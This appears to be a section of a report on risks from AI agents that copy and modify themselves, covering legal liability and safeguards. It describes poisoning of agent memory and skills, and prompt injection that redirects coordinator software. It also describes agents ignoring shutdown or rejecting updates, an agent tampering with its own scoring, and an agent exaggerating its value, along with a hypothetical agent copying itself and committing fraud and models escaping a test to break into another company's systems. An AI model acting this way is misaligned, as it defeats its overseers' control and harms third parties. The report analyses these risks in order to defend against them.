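A warning shown to the agents while they read and rewrote skills cut the rate to at most 1.8% in the main tests. It also made the agents copy harmless code less often, by up to 11.7 percentage points.

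Agents with no fault of their own can also do harm if a fault reaches the software that coordinates them. The survey describes a 2025 study in which Triedman and colleagues used malicious web content to redirect such coordinators. With agents running on GPT-4o, the attacks made the system run harmful code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the coordinator. The attacks could succeed even when individual agents refused the harmful request, because the coordinator passed the work to a component that would carry it out. Testing each copy separately wouldn't reveal this weakness.

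### Why repairs miss some of the damage

Suppose an unverified email convinces the Oslo copy that a supplier has changed its bank account. The copy stores the new details and sends them to the Lima copy and to a customer's agent. When the company discovers the fraud, it can delete the false details from both copies, but it can only warn the customer, because it has no right to edit the customer's agent.

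*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* identifies this lack of authority as a central obstacle to repair. A correction may reach one agent while another keeps a rule that it derived from the same memory. The survey therefore distinguishes three outcomes that could each loosely be called a successful recall: recipients have received a warning, they have confirmed that they withdrew the faulty information, and later tests show that it no longer affects what they do. In the example, a reply from the customer that the entry is gone would confirm the withdrawal, but it wouldn't show that the information had stopped affecting payments, because the customer's agent might already have saved the new account as its default.

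Summaries make the damage harder to find even where the company has full authority. The Oslo copy's first note might read "an unverified email gives new bank details for the supplier". A later summary might shorten this to "the supplier has new bank details". Someone searching for everything based on the email will find the note but miss the summary, which is more dangerous because it reads like an established fact.

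AuthMem-Bench, an experiment in the survey, tested this loss. The two histories in each pair contained the same claim from different sources, only one of which entitled the agent to act on it. In one complete system, agents took the forbidden action 16.9% of the time. When the system stored each memory with a label showing what its source permitted, the rate fell to zero across 350 pairs, and success on permitted actions hardly changed. The agent has to add the label when it first stores the memory, because nobody can work out the source from the shortened text later.

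When an agent turns its experience into skills, the origin of that experience becomes even harder to trace. In the SkillJack study, a safety checker caught 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills an agent had extracted from them. After the researchers deleted the records, 80% of the attacks that had worked through those skills still succeeded. A summary can also create a new fault by joining harmless fragments from different sources into a harmful instruction.

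Better records can prevent some of this. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent whose memory is append-only, meaning new entries never overwrite old ones. An owner could trace each fact to the step that created it and find which email led to the false bank details. But Brady tested the system for 23 days with one agent and one operator. Even a complete log inside the Oslo copy wouldn't give the company access to the customer's agent.

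### A patch that misses 50 copies

Even when a repair works perfectly on every copy it reaches, the remainder can undo it. Suppose a developer patches a harmful rule in a lineage of 1,000 copies, and the patch reaches 950 of them. If the other 50 keep doubling every 3.5 days, as in the earlier example, the number of flawed copies will be back to 1,000 after:

3.5 × log₂(1,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 15 days

If a patch reached 990 of 1,000 copies, the ten it missed would take about 23 days to grow back to 1,000. Cutting the number of missed copies from 50 to ten therefore delays the regrowth by only eight days. At the copying and removal rates used earlier, ten copies would have less than a 1% chance of dying out without further action, compared with 60% for a single copy, so most of the benefit comes from finding the last few.

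Repeated patches would solve the problem if each one missed a random 5% of the flawed copies. The 50 would grow to 200 in a week, and a second patch would leave ten. Those would grow to 40, and a third patch would leave two. But the misses may not be random. Some copies might run on servers the developer can't reach, or have an instruction in their identity file to reject updates, which their own copies would inherit. In that case the 50 would become 200 after one week and 800 after two, however many patches the developer sent.

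Ordinary malware has recovered from a much larger operation than this. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries shut down Emotet, a large malware network, by seizing servers and making arrests. Emotet was spreading again within a year.

### Selection: which changes become common

The patch in this example reduces the number of flawed copies, but it repairs only those that accept updates. The next generation of flawed copies will therefore mostly reject updates, even if no agent wants this to happen.

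The essay that introduced BobClaw bases its main warning on such effects. It counts even a line that an agent adds to its identity file or history as a mutation. Copies that spread well leave more descendants with the same line, so over time the population should become better at spreading and more inclined to do it. This can happen whether an agent's apparent personality is sincere or an imitation, just as a chain letter can spread whether or not it is true.

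The essay argues that these agents would combine advantages that earlier replicators had separately. Computer viruses copy themselves easily but don't adapt intelligently to obstacles, while ideas and chain letters need people to pass them on. An agent can copy a few small files by itself and also think about how to improve the next copy. One reader expected agents to improve their copies routinely, so a successful family would quickly spread wherever there was a similar opportunity.

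A small advantage is enough. Take the earlier lineage, in which each copy starts 0.5 new copies a day and faces removal at a rate of 0.3 a day. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has an instruction to ignore shutdown requests, which lowers its removal rate to 0.2. Its descendants then grow by 0.3 per copy per day and the others by 0.2. If the variant grows at its average rate, it will make up half the population after:

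ln(999) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2) ≈ 69 days

However, the variant's line has a 40% chance of dying out through bad luck. The calculation also assumes that the instruction has no drawbacks and that every copy inherits it.

The essay's author accepts that agents able to mutate and spread may still fail, since many lineages die out. He thinks their success depends largely on how well they hide from model providers and on whether a typical change makes a copy more or less successful than its parent. Early in 2026, he put the chance of serious harm that year below 20%, not counting scams started by people.

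Another reader argued that useful self-copying agents would probably outnumber harmful ones, because fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with trade that benefits both sides. Customers would have reasons to keep useful agents running, and nobody would be trying to shut them down. When a different reader suggested using self-copying agents for defence, the author replied that harmful agents would have an advantage because they could put all their effort into surviving and spreading. Both arguments may be right, since harmful agents could persist as a minority, as spam has alongside honest email, even if most agents were useful.

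The author expected limited harm at first, mainly because model providers could cut the agents off. The open-weight models of early 2026 were poor at long tasks, so an agent attempting them had to use one of a few hosted models. This protection has since weakened. In Zhou and Freeman's October test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the full copying cycle. A provider of hosted models also has to find the agents before it can cut them off. Providers handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, and the author doubts that any easily detected feature will distinguish these agents from ordinary customers.

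*The Selfish Machine* argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. The paper therefore questions Dan Hendrycks's prediction that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources like those of evolved animals. On this view, AI development resembles domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want. Dogs, for example, didn't become more dangerous than wolves.

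This is a good reply when people decide which agents to copy. It is much weaker for a lineage that has escaped control, because people no longer make that choice. The agents might still direct their own evolution by planning changes to their copies, which would make the process less Darwinian without making it serve human interests.

A flaw can also spread when people choose the wrong agent to copy. Suppose they copy whichever agent seems more helpful. One agent does work worth 6 points and describes it honestly, while another does work worth 5 and exaggerates its value by 2. The second agent's work appears to be worth 7, so people copy that agent along with its habit of exaggerating. Choosing agents by objective results would favour the honest one, as long as the agents can't tamper with the measurement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent did tamper with the measurement and earned a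 perfect score.

That case is the clearest evidence of selection so far, although the researchers ran the selection themselves. EVOMAL adds evidence that a harmful pattern can keep reproducing after its source is gone, but it followed skills in a library, not whole agents. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, small models passed on notes, and inheriting them brought improvement, but there was no sign that better notes had outcompeted worse ones. None of these experiments had whole agents compete for money and computing power, so the prediction that the most persistent copies will take over still rests mainly on reasoning like the 69-day calculation.

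*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* similarly concludes that existing studies don't establish how often the changes a single agent keeps make it less safe when nobody is attacking it. It proposes an experiment that could settle the question, in which researchers would give agents only ordinary work, repeat the same safety tests as the agents changed, and record both the changes the agents kept and those they rejected. To study selection among copies, researchers would also have to record how many descendants each version left.

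## Who answers for what a copy does

When repairs fail to stop a harmful copy, the people it harms will want to know who has to pay. Suppose that in March 2027 Marlow, a company in Rotterdam, uses an agent called Quill to sell second-hand office furniture. Quill runs on another firm's hosted model inside a free, open-source harness. Joris, the sales manager, tells Quill to sell as much as it can that month. Quill adds a line to its own instructions, telling it to start another seller whenever enquiries pile up. It then uses Marlow's account to rent a server and starts a copy, Quill-2, which inherits the line. Quill-2 keeps some of its takings in a cryptocurrency wallet, rents a server from a different hosting company and starts Quill-3. In May, Elena, a stranger furnishing her home, loses €8,000 when Quill-3 sells her an antique desk that doesn't exist.

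Elena needs evidence of which copy took her money and where that copy came from. Even a perfect record wouldn't settle who owes her anything, because that is a question of law.

### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee | What its records could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and access to the hosted model | That some agents would exceed their instructions | Which account sent each request |
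| Harness author | Whether agents can edit their own instructions by default | Self-editing, if that was part of the design | The published code, but nothing about Quill |
| Marlow, the deployer | Quill's tools, accounts and spending limit | That an agent with a payment account might spend money unasked | File changes, server bills and Quill's logs |
| Joris, the user | His request | Perhaps pushy selling | His messages to Quill |
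| The two hosts | The servers, which they could shut down | Little, until somebody complained | Who paid, and when each server started |

Nobody in the table decided to defraud Elena. Marlow had the most control at the start, since it could have denied Quill the means to rent a server. It lost much of that control when Quill-2 began paying its own bills, because Marlow had no account with the second host to cancel. The model developer could still have cut off Quill-3, but only if it had known which requests, among those from its many customers, came from a fraudulent furniture seller.

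### Tracing the fraud back to Marlow

To reach Marlow, Elena has to prove that Quill-3 ran the account she paid, that Quill-2 started Quill-3, and that Quill started Quill-2. If she blames the added instruction, she also has to show that Quill had it before the copying began. If each of these four facts is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so her full explanation is more likely false than true.

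The access keys could make this much easier. If Quill-3 called the model with Marlow's key, the developer's logs would connect it to Marlow. If it had opened its own account, Elena might find only a server that someone paid for in cryptocurrency. The name an agent gives itself is weak evidence. In the home-network example from Arbel and colleagues, the agent appears in the log as a particular build of Claude, but anyone could have started that agent or borrowed the name. They add that even careful people who make or use agents have a reason to keep those agents hard to trace, because a traceable agent can get its maker or user sued.

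Elena may not need to know which copy acted. If Marlow answers for both Quill-2 and Quill-3, she can bring a claim against Marlow whichever copy it was. She does need to know which one if she wants someone to shut it down or seize its money.

European law has begun to ease the burden of proof for claimants. Under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant who presents a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

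These rules help only against a defendant the claimant has already found. They would let Elena demand Marlow's server bills, but Marlow can't hand over logs from a machine it never knew about. They also apply only to product liability claims, which are poorly suited to fraud.

### Agency and negligence

Elena can't sue Quill-3, because courts don't treat software as a person that can owe money. Companies have had little success in blaming their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Qu and colleagues describe a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

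Elena's simplest claim depends on the name on the invoice. If Quill-3 traded as Marlow, and Marlow had led customers to believe that its agents could sell on its behalf, a court could hold Marlow to the sale. Marlow would then have to supply a desk or refund the money, even though it had never heard of Quill-3. If Quill-3 traded as "Northside Interiors", Elena did not rely on Marlow's name, so this claim probably fails.

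She could also compare Quill-3 to a dishonest employee. Under the US rules that Arbel and colleagues cite, an employer answers for wrongs it authorised or later approved, and for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the person who did them. It also answers for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, but not for an independent course of conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes. Quill-3 resembles a salesman who cheats to meet a target if it sent its takings to Marlow, but looks more like someone running a private fraud if it spent them on its own servers. If Marlow noticed the extra money and kept it, a court might treat that as approval.

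This is only an analogy, because agency law concerns relations between persons. In Mobley v. Workday (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which supplied AI software to screen job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. The ruling might help someone harmed by a firm that takes over part of a deployer's business, but Marlow's model developer did nothing so specific.

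The remaining claim is negligence, meaning Marlow failed to take reasonable care and this caused the loss. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. Suppose requiring a manager's approval for every new server would have cost Marlow €200 a year, and without it there was a 1% chance each year of a €100,000 loss to strangers. The expected loss is €1,000 a year, five times the cost of preventing it, so Marlow would struggle to defend not requiring approval.

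Blycha and colleagues argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. They would therefore reject a defence from Marlow that nobody could have foreseen a fraud by a copy of a copy. In their view, published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, and agents' unpredictability is itself part of the known risk.

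This argument is persuasive if a court describes the kind of harm broadly, as a stranger's financial loss caused by an agent with access to money. It is less persuasive if the court describes the harm more narrowly, as a fraudulent business that a second-generation copy set up by itself. That choice could decide the case, and the incidents don't settle it. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is the only kind Elena has suffered.

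### California's rule on autonomy

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others share the fault.

If the fraud had happened in California, Marlow couldn't defend itself by arguing that Quill-3 had acted on its own. But it could deny ever using Quill-3, since it had installed only Quill. AB 316 doesn't mention copies, so a court would have to decide whether using an agent includes using the copies it makes of itself. The earlier criteria of sameness give conflicting answers. A court might instead ask whether Marlow's choices led to the chain of copies, which would bring it back to causation and foreseeability.

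The model developer can't use the autonomy defence either, because it developed the AI. But that doesn't make it liable, because Elena would still have to show what it did wrong. The fact that its general-purpose model followed an instruction to sell furniture may not be enough.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The Product Liability Directive covers software, and it doesn't require the injured person to prove carelessness. It applies to products that first reach the EU market, or first come into use there, from 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", which brought in products from the 9th. Each member state has to write the directive into national law.

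The directive wouldn't get Elena's €8,000 back, because it doesn't cover money lost to fraud. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work. A business that lost money to Quill-3 would have no claim either, because only natural persons can claim.

Suppose Quill-3 also sent Elena an order form that corrupted her family photographs. The directive covers this damage and the cost of recovering the photographs. Her claim would then depend on who counts as the manufacturer.

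Marlow might be liable as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and Marlow assembled the model, the harness and the instructions into a working agent. The model developer may also be liable if a defect in its model made the whole agent defective. This applies even though the model runs on the developer's servers, because the directive's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, cover software supplied through the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

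The harness author is probably exempt, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. The exemption doesn't protect Marlow, since a manufacturer is liable for defective components it chose to build in. The hosts probably owe nothing under the directive, because their servers worked properly.

Quill's edit to its own instructions is a harder case. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a modification is "substantial" if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. If Marlow's assessment foresaw that Quill might start more sellers, the edit isn't substantial. Quill is then still Marlow's original product, and a court can consider its ability to learn when judging whether it was safe enough.

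An edit that nobody foresaw may count as a substantial modification. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability, but no person made this edit. According to DataGuidance, when an AI system's continuous learning leads to a substantial modification, the modified product counts as newly made available. That gives the product a new starting date but doesn't identify a new manufacturer.

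Marlow could try to prove that the defect arose after it put Quill into service, which is normally a defence. The defence fails if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control includes consenting to a modification or being able to supply updates. Marlow could edit Quill's files at any time, so it controlled Quill. It couldn't reach Quill-3, so it might argue that its control had ended.

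If a court accepted that argument, companies would be better off losing track of their copies. Elena can reasonably reply that the defect was the line about starting more sellers, which arose while Marlow still controlled Quill. The directive doesn't settle the point, because its drafters were thinking of people who modify products, not products that modify and copy themselves.

Other provisions would help her. If Marlow and the model developer are both liable, she can recover the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to her. She has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and which company is responsible. That start date would matter if investigators took two years to trace Quill-3.

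### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility differently. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. The model developer is therefore a provider, at least of the model, and Marlow is a deployer. Marlow may also be the provider of Quill if it put the assembled agent into service under its own name.

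The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Selling furniture isn't on the high-risk list, but Quill could become a high-risk system if it rewrote its instructions to also assess buyers' creditworthiness before offering them loans. If a court attributed that change to Marlow, Marlow could take on a provider's duties. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also depends on what the provider foresaw or planned in its initial assessment. A provider that plans for its system to keep learning, and documents the limits, therefore has a clearer position than one that lets the system rewrite itself without a plan.

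The Act's duties apply in stages, so which ones applied depends on when a copy acted. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. The Act provides for fines rather than compensation, so even if a regulator fined Marlow, Elena would need a separate claim to recover her money.

### A real case with no chain of copies

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. KQED explains that the models were instructed to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the models were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five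 customer datasets.

OpenAI had developed the models and was running the test, so nobody had to divide the blame among several firms. Even so, Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A stranger like Elena, facing a copy on an unknown server, would find it much harder to trace the source.

Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve everything related to the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", as quoted in Smalley's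 *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. A problem shared by other laboratories is a reason for rules that cover the whole industry, but it is a weaker answer to a claim of negligence, because a widely known risk is easier to foresee.

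The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each entity, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter far more than the penalties.

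In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four similar cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Engineers need to know about both problems, but neither makes a model able to compensate anyone. The responsibility stays with the people and companies that trained the models and ran the tests.

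These incidents show that the developer is the obvious party to hold liable under existing law when it is known, solvent and running the agents itself. The proposals for new legal forms mainly address cases like Elena's, where those conditions may not hold.

### Tying every copy to a person

In a March 2026 article for the Institute for Law and AI, Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean a reliable connection between each action of an AI system and a responsible human. They compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Blycha and colleagues point out that existing technical systems can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

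Blycha and colleagues propose a registry in which every AI system is a legal object attached to one or more identified persons. Software would check a machine-readable set of legal conditions when the agent acts, and the responsible person could revoke its authority. They count an agent's copy of itself as an agent, and they argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, so a copy would in effect have to be registered to do business with those organisations. A host that followed these rules would either have refused to rent a server to Quill-2 or have had a record leading back to Marlow.

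Because agents may start many short-lived copies, Arbel and colleagues would register the group instead of each copy. An agent with the group's main digital key can give each copy a limited token, such as one that lets it spend up to $100. A bank or host then checks the token against a public register. Arbel and colleagues expect each check to take a fraction of a second. At 0.3 seconds each, 17 checks in a row would take about five seconds. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the tokens back to the main key and the group's owner.

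Registration solves much of the evidence problem for agents that take part, but it doesn't determine whether the registered person is at fault. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, also doubt that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would be enough, because owners can die, hide behind anonymous companies, or argue that they couldn't foresee what their agent did.

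### Making the agent pay

Some proposals would make the agent itself answerable. Arbel and colleagues argue that employers can't watch every employee, which is why the law punishes employees as well as the firms they work for. To punish AI systems too, the law would need "thick identity", a way to sort them into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that caused the harm.

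As with the Oslo and Lima copies, punishing Quill-2 might not deter Quill-3. If the two share a goal, the law has to penalise both, but nobody can reliably tell by inspecting them whether they share one.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued, and anything an AI does with the A-corp's key counts as the A-corp's own act. The AI in charge has a reason to share control only with systems that share its goals, because others might waste the money it needs. A-corps that choose these systems badly will tend to run out of money. Over time, those that remain should act like single agents, without anyone having to settle the philosophical question of what an AI agent is.

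Qu and colleagues make a more limited proposal, in which an agent would have just enough legal personality to be sued, fined or restrained by a court, and would have to carry insurance or post a bond. Courts could freeze or seize its assets, while people who had materially enabled or benefited from its deployment would remain liable. Leibo and colleagues support such designs more generally by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart. An agent might then be open to penalties without having a vote or any claim to be conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, and courts can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach, without anyone having to believe that the river or the ship can think.

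All three proposals assume that an agent will change its behaviour to protect its resources. Arbel and colleagues support this with an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. The simulation is some evidence that models can take a penalty into account, but it doesn't show that an agent pursuing a real goal for months would do so reliably.

Penalties also deter an agent less when it has few assets, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose Quill-3 is an A-corp with €3,000, gains €8,000 by cheating Elena, and has a 10% chance of getting caught. It can lose at most €11,000, so its expected loss is at most €1,100, far less than it gains. The penalty would have to exceed €80,000 to deter the fraud at that rate of detection. Legal personality would therefore have to come with a requirement for capital or insurance.

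Selection might not solve this, because markets remove A-corps that lose money, not those that cheat successfully. Owners could also weaken the incentive by withdrawing the A-corp's money as dividends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disliked an AI's goals might do this, but they think the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let its AI systems keep some money for their own use.

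### Two tests of the proposals

The table compares what Elena might recover in two situations. In one, Quill-3 is registered, has €3,000 and belongs to Marlow, a solvent company. In the other, Quill-3 is unregistered and only it has the key to its wallet, Marlow's only owner has died, and the company no longer exists.

| Approach | Registered copy with a solvent owner | Unregistered copy with no living owner |
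|---|---|---|
| Present law | Up to €8,000, if Marlow is bound by the sale or was negligent | Nothing, unless another party was at fault |
| A-corp | €3,000; the rest only if the owner is also liable | Perhaps a payment from a business that failed to check for credentials |
| Limited personality | €3,000 and any insurance or bond; then a claim on those who enabled or profited from the agent | A claim on the same people, if she can find them |
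| Registry without personhood | Whatever Marlow owes under ordinary law | No registered person to sue |
| Personhood as a bundle of duties | Any money or insurance the agent had to set aside | A court could outlaw the copy but might find nothing to seize |

The middle column shows why people fear that personhood would shield companies. With an A-corp, Elena could be €5,000 short because its owners normally risk only what they have invested. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with and that capped the owner's liability. The cap makes the fund useful to the owner but leaves the victim with the rest of the loss.

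Arbel and colleagues reply that owners with limited liability can still be held liable. Courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, when owners mix its money with their own, or when they use it to hide a fraud. An owner who orders a wrong remains responsible for it, as does a developer who negligently creates a harmful system. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that owners were escaping liability too easily. Marlow could also put Quill into an ordinary limited company today, so the A-corp's protection wouldn't be completely new.

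The reply works better in theory than it would for Elena, who would have to pay for a second, more difficult legal argument to get her remaining €5,000. That argument could cost more than she would recover. Qu and colleagues deal with the danger more directly. They warn that people might deliberately use an agent's legal personality to pass on the cost of harm, and they keep human liability in place from the start.

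Their phrase "materially enable" would need limits, though. The harness author enabled Quill, but also thousands of harmless agents, and could hardly be held liable for all their mistakes. Qu and colleagues would hold people responsible especially when they left out safeguards required by law, which is a reasonable place to draw the line. Profit can also be evidence of responsibility. In the dual-wallet arrangement described earlier, the copies' payments to their developer would help show who benefited.

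Blycha and colleagues avoid the shield by keeping AI systems as registered objects attached to existing persons, so no new person stands between Elena and Marlow. But the registry is little help when no existing person is left, and they list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

The last column is harder for every proposal. Leibo and colleagues address this case by comparing an ownerless agent to a ship, but a ship is valuable, sits in a harbour and can't duplicate itself. A court that seized Quill-3's files would gain almost nothing of value, and another copy could carry on. Leibo and colleagues recognise that agents could escape penalties by cloning themselves and getting new credentials, much as some business owners close an indebted company and open another. They suggest recording each agent's parents, putting new agents on probation, and passing some of the penalty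 to supervisors and future members of the lineage. These measures all depend on a record that Quill-3 doesn't have.

Its wallet is also hard to reach, because only Quill-3 has the key. A court could seize the money if it passed through an exchange or a bank, but threats of punishment wouldn't make Quill-3 give up the key.

The remaining option is to make it harder for unregistered agents to operate. Arbel and colleagues would require businesses to check an agent's credentials, and might make those that don't jointly liable for the harm. Elena could then sue the host that rented a server to Quill-3 without checking who was behind it. Leibo and colleagues would have model providers refuse service to agents that have lost their registration. Neither measure would stop a copy that ran an open-weight model on stolen computing power. Qu and colleagues accept that regulation can't eliminate anonymous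 deployments by people who don't fear the law.

Elena could still receive compensation even if nobody identifies the copy. Under the Product Liability Directive, member states can use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for people who can't recover damages because nobody is liable, or because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. These schemes should preferably not rely on public money, so a levy on AI companies could pay for one. Many countries already compensate victims of hit-and-run drivers from a similar fund, supported by insurers. The provision covers only the kinds of damage the directive lists, which would include the loss of Elena's photographs but not of her €8,000. To cover fraud, a government would have to create a broader scheme and decide how much proof to require that the fraudster was an AI agent.

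## Records, limits and stops for agents that copy or change themselves

By the time Quill-3 cheated Elena, it was running on a server that Marlow didn't know about, and a court could do little. Marlow had better chances to intervene earlier, when Quill edited its instructions, when it rented a server, and while Quill-2 still used Marlow's accounts. Safeguards can act before a change, during copying, while an agent runs, or after something has gone wrong. Each depends on someone controlling something the agent needs, such as its files, money or model.

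| When it acts | Safeguard | What it assumes | Agents that escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a change | External review | The reviewer sees the whole change and doesn't share the agent's mistakes | Agents whose owners turn review off |
| Before a change | Protected files | The agent can't take administrator control of its machine | Agents with full access to the host |
| Before a change | Tests on the changed agent | The tests cover what changed | Agents that change again after the test |
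| At copying | Permission | The agent has no other way to start a copy | Agents with their own hosting account |
| At copying | Spending cap | All the agent's money passes through one account | Agents with their own income or stolen computing power |
| At copying | Short-lived credentials | Services reject expired keys | Agents that have opened accounts themselves |
| At copying | Signed record of parent and version | Hosts and customers ask to see it | Copies that deal only with those who don't ask |
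| While running | Logs | The agent can't edit them, and someone checks them | Copies on machines that send no logs |
| While running | Limits by model providers and hosts | The company can recognise the agent | Open-weight models on private or captured machines |
| While running | Emergency stop | It reaches every copy | Copies outside the system that it controls |
| Afterwards | Cancelling credentials | The copies still need them | Copies that pay their own way |
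| Afterwards | Finding copies | They left traces in known accounts | Copies that used unknown ones |
| Afterwards | Rollback | A clean saved state of both files and memory exists | Copies that the owner can't reach |

### Reviewing a change before it takes effect

An agent that edits itself shouldn't also decide whether the edit is good. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a design, not yet built, in which the agent can only suggest changes. A separate system holds the rules, tests, audit log, spending limits and shutdown controls. It runs under a different administrator's account and, for high-risk agents, may run on a different machine. If a rule is missing or a test is inconclusive, the system refuses the change.

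A changed agent replaces the old one only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its results on tasks it hasn't seen improve by a set margin.
- Its safety score reaches a set minimum.
- Its risk score exceeds the old version's by no more than a set amount.
- It gains no permission that the owner hasn't approved.
- The record of the change is complete, and a rollback is available.

The limit on added risk applies only to the change from one version to the next, so small increases can still add up over many versions until the agent reaches the safety minimum.

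Yang also grades changes by risk, so that owners can examine the riskier ones more closely. Changes to memory rank as low to moderate, changes to weights as high, and changes to the agent's method of improving itself as high to very high. The grade for memory looks too low, because in the test by Shao and colleagues, changes to memory alone made the coding agent refuse far less often.

### Ouroboros, an agent that rewrites its own harness

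*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with some of these features. One agent built on it, Hope, had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It rewrote its own harness while it ran, and talked with about 3,600 people over email, Discord, voice calls and other channels. People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which ones to pursue.

The design separates a launcher, which starts and stops the agent, from a repository, which holds the agent's code and a history of every change. The repository contains the prompts, the tools, the main task loop and even the code that reviews the agent's edits. The agent can't use its ordinary tools to change the files that govern it, or to replace its "constitution", a list of principles that the harness reloads from disk on every cycle. It can rewrite its identity profile but can't delete it. Its spending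 limit is outside its control. The owner chooses how much else it may change:

| Mode | What the agent may edit in its own repository |
|---|---|
| Light | Nothing |
| Advanced | Ordinary code, but not the governance files |
| Pro | Governance files too, if the edit passes review |

Each edit goes through four steps:

1. The software runs fixed checks, such as whether the edit has a proper version number.
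2. It computes a fingerprint of the edit, a short code that changes if the text does.
3. Several language models review the edit against the constitution. If too few of them respond, the edit can't pass.
4. The software computes the fingerprint again and cancels the edit if the two don't match.

The last step prevents an agent from submitting a harmless edit and replacing it with a different one during the review. In the more thorough of two settings, another model also examines the edit's effects on the whole repository, but an owner can choose the setting that skips this examination.

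Switching to a different model also counts as a change that needs an audit. An agent that can choose its own model could move to one that refuses fewer requests, and its users might see no difference in the interface.

The agent Hope made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and its repository records 1,085 self-modifications, nearly seven a day. Reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts, but this rate doesn't show whether they blocked the right edits or how many harmful ones they missed. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots.

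One of Hope's repairs shows how an agent can influence its own review without meaning to. Its deep self-reviews kept failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model. Hope rewrote the software that assembles this material so that it prioritizes files that many others depend on. The repair was sensible, but the reviewer would now be more likely to miss a harmful edit in a file that few others use.

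An operator stops the agent by sending the command "/panic" over a private channel. The supervising software intercepts the command and ends the agent and every process it has started. The agent's code never handles the command, so the agent can't delay it.

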